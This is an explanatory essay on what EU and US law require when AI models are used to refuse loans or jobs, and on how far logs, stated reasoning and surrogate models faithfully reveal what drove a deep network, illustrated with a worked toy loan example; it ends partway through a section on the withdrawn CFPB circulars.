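# Explaining AI decisions: what the law requires, and how far logs, stated reasoning and surrogate models reveal what drove a deep network

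## What would it mean for a deep network to give a reason?

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Suppose Marta, who earns €30,000 a year and owes €20,000, asks her bank for another loan. The bank's model gives her application a low score, the bank refuses her, and she asks why. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere entitle some people in her position to an answer. But the model is a deep network, which computes its output through many layers of learned numerical weights, none of which a person could read as a rule. Organisations cannot read reasons directly from the network, so they offer substitutes. How useful a substitute is depends on what Marta, her bank and its regulator need a reason for.

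### From application to score

Some models do hold their reasons in readable form. A linear model multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

The x's are the facts, the k's are the coefficients, and a₀ is a baseline. As Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a fact's influence and the size gives its strength. Even this reading becomes unreliable when facts are correlated, as income and rent tend to be.

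A deep network starts from the same list of facts. Its first layer consists of many small calculations called units. Each unit multiplies every input by its own weight for that input, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The most common function turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The next layer repeats the procedure on the first layer's results, and so on through the network. The last layer produces a single number, z, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a score between 0 and 1. Marta's bank approves applications that score 0.5 or more.

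A toy network with a single unit shows how a weight's effect can vary between applicants. Income and debts are counted in tens of thousands of euros, so Marta's are 3 and 2. The unit computes h = max(0, income − 2 × debts), and z = 2h − 1. For Marta, 3 − 4 is negative, so h is 0, z is −1 and her score is 0.27. If she earned €5,000 more, h would still be 0 and her score would not change. Another applicant with the same income but debts of only €10,000 scores 0.73, and the same raise would lift that score to 0.88. The weight on income is 1 in both cases, but the raise changes only the second applicant's score, so the weight can't be given as the reason for either result.

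Real networks have anything from thousands to many billions of weights, and each unit in the second layer combines the results of the units in the first, so the effect of Marta's income depends on everything else in her application. No one chose the weights to have particular meanings. The developers start with random values, run past loans through the network and compare its scores with what the borrowers went on to do. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The bank can print every multiplication that produced Marta's score. The printout would be complete and accurate, but neither she nor the bank's staff could find a stated reason for the refusal in it.

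### Explaining and justifying

Such a sentence could be an explanation or a justification. An explanation is an account of what caused a model to give a particular output. A justification is an account of why a decision is right or permissible under some standard, whatever caused it. Everyday speech and some of the literature use "reason" for both. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) describes an explanation as the reasons or justifications for an outcome, but then sets a causal test, that an observer should be able to tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output.

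Suppose the bank's written policy rules out new loans for anyone whose debts exceed half their annual income, and Marta's debts come to two-thirds of hers. The loan manager can justify the refusal from the policy alone, without knowing what caused the score. Now suppose that her postcode did most to lower the score, and that the network would have passed her with a different postcode. The policy still justifies the refusal, but it doesn't explain why the network rejected her. If she owed only €10,000, the policy would no longer support the refusal, and the fact that her postcode caused it would be her best evidence against the bank. *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) gives a starker example, in which an applicant named Nora is rejected and her ethnicity may be among the causes.

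Philosophers draw much the same distinction for human action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government has a good reason to tax sugary drinks, since the tax will help reduce child obesity, but imposes it because some ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that the cause matters even when the outcome is right, because people need protection against decisions that are right only by accident. A network that refuses Marta because of her postcode will also refuse her neighbour, whose finances may be sound.

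Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, to mean whether an organisation can defend using a model at all on everyone it will score. Part of the evidence is the model's track record, which experts have to produce. A model can have an excellent track record and still be wrong about Marta.

An auditor also cannot judge a model's fairness by the quality of its explanations, at least in the one setting that El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) examined in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They used 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to train and test a language model that predicts which articles of the Convention a case involves, and added a training penalty meant to weaken stereotyped associations. With the penalty, accuracy held steady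 and the disparities between demographic groups did not shrink, but in all five training runs the explanations got worse at picking out words that were enough to reproduce the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also be false without its reader being able to tell. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it matches what drove the model's output.

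Suppose the bank writes to Marta that her debts are too high for her income. She finds that convincing, as most people would, but if her postcode drove the score, the letter is plausible and unfaithful. Now suppose the bank writes that her score fell because she applied late at night and has had her phone number for less than a year. She may take this for a mistake or an insult. But the network may have learned that pattern from past defaults, in which case the letter is faithful, though few people would believe it.

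Plausible explanations are easy to generate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that developers train on explanations written by people and use to explain a model's decisions. The training makes its output resemble human explanations, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the output matches the model's computation. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) similarly argues that a language model can predict what people will choose and give persuasive reasons for the choice without explaining it.

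Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because a judge given no explanation would have kept some doubts. Asking readers to rate explanations does not prevent this, because a reader who could check an explanation against the network would not have needed it. Establishing faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

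Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so for some inputs it will differ from what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and for which inputs. An explanation based on income and debts might be close enough for most of the bank's customers but badly wrong for those in Marta's postcode.

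### What reasons are for

Lawyers have dealt with these questions for longer than engineers have. In public administration, the principle of motivation requires an authority to state the legal grounds for a decision and the relevant facts. According to *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), the purpose is to let citizens understand the decision so that they can contest it. For automated decisions, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) adds the aim of helping people change their behaviour to get a better result next time, which requires different information.

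To understand the refusal, Marta needs a short and reasonably faithful account of the main factors. To correct a refusal based on wrong data, she may need only a copy of the data, for example if the bank recorded her debts as €20,000 when she owes €2,000. Contesting the refusal means challenging it as wrong and seeking its reversal. For that, she needs to know both the factors and the standard they should have met, because learning that her postcode counted helps her only if she can argue that it should not have. Recourse means changing her own circumstances to get a better decision, assuming the first was correct. For that, she needs to know which steps within her power would change the result. In the toy network, paying off €7,500 of debt would bring her exactly to the cut-off.

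A supervisor has little use for such explanations when they concern only one customer. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure should differ by audience, and that error rates and how they vary across groups can show the public where a system needs closer scrutiny without revealing trade secrets or helping applicants to game it. A supervisor also needs to know who is answerable. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists this as a separate type of explanation, alongside what influenced the outcome, why the standards are just and how to obtain a correction. It holds that supplying one of these does not automatically supply the others.

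The remaining purpose is discipline, which is the hardest to carry over to a machine. A loan officer who must write down her reasons has reason to slow down and avoid decisions she could not defend. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that reason-giving partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its agents decide in real time. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue that this discipline depends on pressure on a human mind. An algorithm has no reputation to protect, and an explanation produced afterwards does not change the prediction. They find four purposes of reason-giving in law: better decisions, due process, respect for human agency, and the authority of the decision-maker. They conclude that explanations for end users serve only the last of these well, which alarms them because a fluent explanation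 can lead people to trust a bad decision.

Their argument is persuasive about the network but less so about the bank. People chose the training data, bought or built the system and set the cut-off at 0.5. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that explanations might influence such people but expect the effect to be small, though they don't measure it. Cofone and Strandburg instead count developers and deployers as the decision-makers, and think some will use opacity to hide bias or neglected work. On that view, a duty to give reasons can still discipline developers and deployers, provided the reasons cover their choices as well as the factors in Marta's score.

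### Three substitutes

Since the network's weights cannot serve as reasons, organisations turn to three other things.

An event log is an automatic record of a system's inputs, outputs, versions, times and tool calls (requests to other software). The log entry for Marta's case would contain the figures the system received about her, the model version that scored them and the score it returned.

Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. If the bank used a language model to assess applications, the text might go through Marta's income, debts and employment before recommending refusal.

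A surrogate model, or proxy model, is a simpler model that developers fit to imitate a complex one and interpret in its place. The bank could fit a short linear formula to the network's scores for applicants like Marta and base the reasons it gives her on the formula's coefficients.

### How well people explain themselves

A human loan officer cannot inspect her own neurons either. In the best-known study of how people explain their own choices, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and say why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from general theories of what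 is likely to influence a choice, so their reports are right when the real cause is an obvious one. They conceded that some participants may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

*Stranger than Fiction* sets out another reading, in which a person may hear "why?" as a request for a justification and never try to identify the cause.

Choice-blindness experiments seemed to go further, with people giving reasons for choices they had not made. In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and in three of 15 trials researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants reported the swap in only 13% of those trials, and some, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. Newer work makes this result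 less striking. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped pictures on a screen and found that participants' pupils widened whether or not they reported the swap; many had noticed and kept quiet. These participants had five seconds to look and faced no sleight of hand, so the swaps were probably easier to notice than in the original experiment.

People can explain their choices much more accurately than the stockings experiment suggests. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices at 0.57 on average for films and at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes.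 Observers who had seen the same choices were less accurate, which suggests that participants had some introspective access to how they had chosen. People's explanations of their own choices are therefore sometimes faithful and sometimes only plausible, and they may sincerely believe them in both cases.

This excuses the bank from giving a complete mechanical account of its model, which would be odd to require. As *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) remarks, a hiring committee tells a candidate that her references were unconvincing without describing what happened in its members' brains. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) adds that officials, too, may write justifications after the fact, and that legal rules against this have limited effect because nobody can see into an official's reasoning.

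The opacity of human judgement does not excuse an unfaithful letter to Marta. Institutions know about that opacity and have adopted safeguards against it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) mentions written criteria, training on unconscious bias, and panels that decide together. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a network loses whatever protection those safeguards gave unless it replaces them too, and any flaw in the network recurs in every application it scores. The bank can also run Marta's application through the network again with only the postcode changed. It could not run the same test on a loan officer, who would remember the first reading.

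## What must be explained under European law?

Marta could rely on three European laws when asking her bank for an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers automated decisions that use personal data. A 2023 directive on consumer credit covers loans, and the AI Act of 2024 covers uses it lists as high-risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest ruling on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), a GDPR case that began with a mobile phone contract.

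### A contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the court papers call CK. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets people ask about automated decisions. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process their data, must answer.

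Dun & Bradstreet objected that further details were a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), because CK could not understand how her score came about from what the company had told her, which was the score itself and that certain socio-demographic data had been weighted equally. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined to act, although the company had supplied nothing more. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to determine exactly what the company had to disclose to her.

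An expert appointed by that court wanted four things disclosed: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the answer. The judges had reason to want a check. The information CK had received said her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month, so the company seemed to have described a calculation that had not decided her case.

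The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which rules on the meaning of EU law, what makes information "meaningful", whether the information must enable a person to contest the decision, and what happens when it includes trade secrets or other people's data. It also asked whether the information must be full enough for the recipient to determine whether the decision was really based on it, which amounts to a question about faithfulness.

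### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. This wording draws partly on other language versions of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles, and the judges treated the versions as complementary.

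Their main argument was that someone subject to a solely automated decision must understand the reasons for it to make proper use of her rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. Those rights generally let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. The explanation must therefore be relevant, concise, intelligible and easy to access.

A controller therefore cannot meet this requirement by handing over only a complex formula, or by describing every step of the processing in detail. Marta could not base an objection on a printout of every multiplication behind her score. A controller also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. The explanation must at least let the person understand which of her personal data the controller used.

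For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. In the toy network of the previous section, the bank could tell Marta that she would have reached the cut-off with €7,500 less debt. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The bank can confirm it by running her application again with the lower figure, but it describes only how the network behaves, not the calculation inside. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, expects counterfactuals to become useful well beyond this case, but cautions that the Court was responding to unusual facts, in which a possibly incorrect high score had led to a refusal.

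The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, so Dun & Bradstreet may still be able to keep its formula from CK. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that an Austrian court applied the judgment three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the standard.

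The judgment also settled an older dispute about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, and cited Recital 71 in support. Sceptics had good textual arguments against such a right. Article 22(3) does not mention explanation, and the words "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not bind. Article 15(1)(h) also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, under which organisations must inform people when they obtain their data, usually before any decision has been made. On the sceptics' reading, a general description of the system would therefore be enough. Radtke favours the reading the Court adopted. An access request comes later and concerns one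 person, he argues, so it would be pointless if it produced only the same general description again.

### When a score is itself the decision

CK's claim depended on Article 22, which restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. But Dun & Bradstreet had only sold a score, and it was the mobile operator that had decided to turn her away.

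The Court of Justice had dealt with this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a ruling of 7 December 2023 about a German credit agency. Under the ruling, the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, in the wording Rijo quotes. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, describes the test as whether the lender gives the score a determining role. Without such a rule, each company could say the other was responsible, since the agency calculates the score and the lender refuses the applicant.

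A lender might also try to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer confirm each refusal. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies if the officer at Marta's bank confirms every score without reviewing it. If the officer studies the file and sometimes overrules the network, the decision may fall outside Article 22, and Marta would then lose the firmest part of the GDPR's right to an explanation. She would find it hard to tell which kind of review her application had received.

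### Overlapping rights

The two newer laws omit the word "solely". Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The directive works through national laws, which have had to apply since 20 November 2026. Marta can ask the lender for human intervention, express her own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. She can also ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

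The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer. Article 13 covers the information the provider must give the deployer.

| Provision | Trigger | What is due, and from whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | At least every solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller explains the logic involved, the significance and the expected consequences | 25 May 2018 |
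| GDPR, Article 22 | The same decisions | The controller may take them only under a contract, a law or explicit consent, with safeguards such as human intervention and a way to contest | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender explains the assessment, offers human intervention and reviews the decision on request | 20 November 2026 |
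| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer explains the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A high-risk system | The provider makes it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

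Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Article 86 excludes one of them, critical infrastructure, and under its third paragraph it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers it. Radtke, writing about the GDPR, thinks that most of Article 86 is displaced but that people can still use it to get an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure. The words "to the extent" favour Radtke's approach, in which the older right displaces only the part of Article 86 that it duplicates. The difference is small for Marta, since the directive already entitles her to know how the automated processing affected the decision.

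Article 86 would matter more to a job applicant. If a recruiter reads a shortlist produced by software and then makes a real choice, the decision is not solely automated, as the GDPR right requires, and no credit law applies. Article 86 requires only that the deployer decide on the basis of the system's output. Radtke sees no significant difference in scope between the two rights, but that seems to give too little weight to the word "solely" in the GDPR.

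Deployers can explain only what they know, so Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems clear enough for deployers to understand the results. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that explanations of individual outputs come with a standard card to help meet this duty. But providers may depend on other companies for the information. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on an example recruitment system that passes CVs through another company's general-purpose language model. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the language model's maker. Its customers then struggle to oversee the system, and applicants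 are worse off too.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the recitals, this was because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation.

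Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, holds that Article 86 has nonetheless applied since 2 August 2026. People would then have a right to an explanation, but the duty to keep logs, which might help a company give an accurate one, would not begin until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states instead that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the timetable for high-risk systems.

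Mahale is right about Article 113, which sets the dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another name for the same regulation, amends that article to postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date applies to it. Lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the list if they had wanted to postpone it too.

But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Article 6, which belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists these rules among those that don't apply until December 2027. If a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, Article 86 can't yet apply to any system. The list of systems in Annex III, which Mahale's side could cite in reply, doesn't by itself show which ones count as high-risk, because Article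 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle for Mahale, and it could outlast the delay. As amended, it covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the Chapter III rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The regulation will apply to the operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Every system now in use falls into this group, and none can yet have met the condition. On a literal reading, no deployer owes anyone an Article 86 explanation today. A bank that kept an unchanged model might owe none in 2028 either. According to the recitals, placing a single unit on the market in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model on the same terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.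 Tech Policy Press pointed out this gap in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* while the delay was still being negotiated.

A court could read Article 111(2) more narrowly, because the recital that explains it is mostly about giving providers time and sparing existing products new certification, which is a separate matter from a person's right to an explanation. The literal reading still seems stronger. Anyone who wants an explanation before December 2027 would do better to ask under the GDPR or, for a loan, under the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive.

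### The Uber fine

Regulators already enforce the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, and the CNIL cooperated. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

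Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found that nobody at Uber took part in these decisions, and that blocked drivers lost their income from the platform. This breached Article 22. PPC Land reports a separate ground in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, which is that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers about the automated decisions.

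Uber plans to appeal. It told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers. The authority fined Uber because it found that no human took part in the decisions and that drivers received too little information. Neither finding required it to establish what had driven the software's decision about any particular driver, or to compare an explanation with the software's calculations.

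The text of Article 22 may change. The European data protection authorities read it as a prohibition that binds companies whether or not anyone objects, and Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change that reading. The Commission's proposals on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the rest of its digital package is still in the legislative process. The German consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the rest in the first half of 2027. The present Article 22 remains in force until then.

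### Must the explanation be faithful?

None of these provisions uses the word "faithful" as a standard for explanations. The nearest equivalent is "actually applied", in the Court of Justice's reading of Article 15(1)(h). In that case, Dun & Bradstreet had described an equal weighting that led to a good score, while the profiling used against CK had led to a bad one. The judges held that, if this discrepancy was established, the company had to explain how it had obtained the actual profiling result. A bank that blames Marta's debts when her postcode drove the score would fail that test, even if its letter convinced her.

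The law is less clear about how closely the explanation must match the model's computation. An explanation of "procedure and principles" can be fairly general, and because it must be concise, the controller has to leave things out. The Court did not set a limit on what the controller may omit. In the toy network, Marta would have reached the cut-off with €7,500 less debt or with €15,000 more income, and the bank could truthfully report either. If a real network would also have approved her with a different postcode, a letter that gave only the debt figure would be accurate but would leave out her best argument against the refusal. The Court's requirement that she understand which data the bank used should at least force the bank to mention the postcode. It is debatable whether the bank must also reveal how much the postcode counted.

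The wording of the other provisions is weaker on this point. The Consumer Credit Directive also refers to the "logic" of the processing, so courts may well interpret it as the Court interpreted the GDPR, but they have not yet done so. Article 86 of the AI Act requires a deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Marta's bank could arguably do that by stating that the score was decisive and that her debts exceeded its limit, without examining how the network produced the score. Under Article 13, deployers must be able to interpret and use the output. A badly unfaithful explanation would presumably fall short of that standard, but the article contains no measure of faithfulness.

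Even an honest deployer with full access to its system would have to decide what counts as a main element. Mahale simulated a four-step automated process in which one step retrieved a piece of information, a later step usually acted on it, and the other two had no effect. A rule for finding where the outcome became inevitable identified the acting step in all 60 runs. A rule for finding the step whose own action made the most difference identified the retrieval step in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible and notes that none of the records required by the AI Act would show which question the provider had answered. Article 86 does not specify which of the two a deployer should answer. The simulated process was artificial and very simple, and real systems are likely to offer more room for choice.

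Górski reads the right to an explanation as including a legal justification as well as a technical account. He argues that technical explanations often obscure the reasons for a decision and produce a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper and consumers learn nothing they can use. A legal justification would help Marta, but she would still need a faithful explanation of her score, because the justification may not reflect what caused it.

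The Vienna court also asked whether the information must allow the recipient to determine that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice answered this together with two other questions, saying that the controller must explain what it actually applied. It did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, and it did not endorse the expert's list of comparison scores. If the company claims that the material needed for a check is secret or concerns other people, it must submit that material to the supervisory authority or a court. Either could then compare the explanation with the real calculation, but the Court of Justice did not specify how to do so or how closely the two must match.

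## What reasons must be given in the United States and elsewhere?

American credit law is older than the European rules. It is also more practical, because it includes guidance on how to determine which reasons to give. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of it, publishes an official commentary on how to comply.

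Suppose Marta applies for the same loan in Colorado. The bank must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving the information it needs. If it refuses her, it must state the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or the qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person or a model refused her, so she doesn't have to show that the decision was solely automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR would require. If a model rejects her application, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes the model but a loan officer turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed. The act gives her no appeal, though she can sue a lender that breaks the rules.

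### "Factors actually considered or scored"

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This wording plainly favors a faithful reason over a plausible one, though it doesn't use the word "faithful" either. A lender must disclose the real factor, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If Marta's score fell because she applied late at night and had a new phone number, the bank would have to tell her so.

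The notice can be very short, though, because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". There is no fixed number of reasons. According to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help, but the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. Marta could receive a letter listing four factors and still not know how much each one mattered or what would have changed the result. She would learn more from the counterfactual statement that the Court of Justice suggested.

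A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The commentary treats those factors as reasons for the score, so the lender must still give the applicant its own reasons for the refusal. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant refused after a lender reads their rental history has different rights under the Act depending on how the lender obtained that history.

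### Reasons from a scorecard

The commentary's methods for picking reasons suit a traditional credit scorecard, which adds up the points an applicant gets for each factor. The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 108, and Marta scores 85.

| Factor | Marta | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 15 | 32 | −17 | 40 | −25 |
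| Payment history | 40 | 44 | −4 | 58 | −18 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | −10 | 22 | −12 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 14 | +6 | 25 | −5 |
| Total | 85 | 110 | −25 | 145 | −60 |

The bank may compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It then gives as reasons the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

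Marta's debts are the top reason in both comparisons. The second reason, if the bank gives one, is length of residence when it compares her with people who just passed, and payment history when it compares her with all applicants. The first comparison explains why she missed the pass mark, and the second explains why she did worse than a typical applicant. She might act differently depending on which letter she gets.

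So even with a scorecard, the bank has a choice to make. Once it has chosen, the gaps add up to exactly the difference between the totals, and Marta's gap on debts stays at −17 whatever her payment history or job. An examiner with the table could redo the calculation in a minute.

### Reasons from a network

The toy network has no points to compare. It approves an applicant if its output, z = 2 × max(0, income − 2 × debts) − 1, is at least 0. Marta's income of 3 and debts of 2 (in tens of thousands) give a z of −1. Another applicant, Ben, has an income of 3.5 and debts of 1.5, so his z is 0 and he just passes.

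To find out which of Marta's two figures was to blame, the bank could substitute Ben's figures for hers one at a time. With Ben's income and her own debts, 3.5 − 4 is negative and z stays at −1. With Ben's debts and her own income, 3 − 3 is 0 and z again stays at −1, so by this test neither figure made a difference.

The bank could just as reasonably start from Ben. If it gives him Marta's income, 3 − 3 is 0 and z drops to −1. If it gives him her debts, 3.5 − 4 is negative and z again drops to −1. Measured this way, each factor accounts for the whole shortfall. If the bank changes both figures in turn, the one it changes first accounts for all of it.

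The possible reasons for Marta's result also depend on the choice of Ben as the comparison. An applicant with her income and debts of 1.25 would just pass, and if the bank compared her with that person, debts would be the only possible reason. Income would be the only possible reason if the bank instead chose an applicant with her debts and an income of 4.5, who would also just pass. Because income and debts interact, neither has a separate score that the bank could compare with an average.

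The commentary doesn't resolve this, because its test for other methods is their similarity to two comparisons that need a score for each factor, which a network with interacting inputs doesn't produce. A lender with hundreds of inputs and a free choice of method and comparison group has some room to keep an awkward factor, such as a postcode, out of the top four without writing anything it knows to be false.

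In practice, lenders that use machine-learning models calculate each factor's contribution after the model has produced a score, usually by feature attribution. This divides responsibility for the score among the inputs, and the lender reports the inputs that lowered it most. SHAP, the best-known method, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change, so it would split the gap between Marta's score and Ben's equally between income and debts. That convention is sensible, but the bank could defend others.

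### The withdrawn circulars

Federal regulators addressed complex models directly for about three years. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, lenders owe specific reasons even when the model does not allow them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, a lender that can't explain a model's refusals can't lawfully use the model to refuse people. In a footnote, the CFPB added that attribution and similar methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This validation requirement came closer to a legal test of faithfulness than anything in the European texts.

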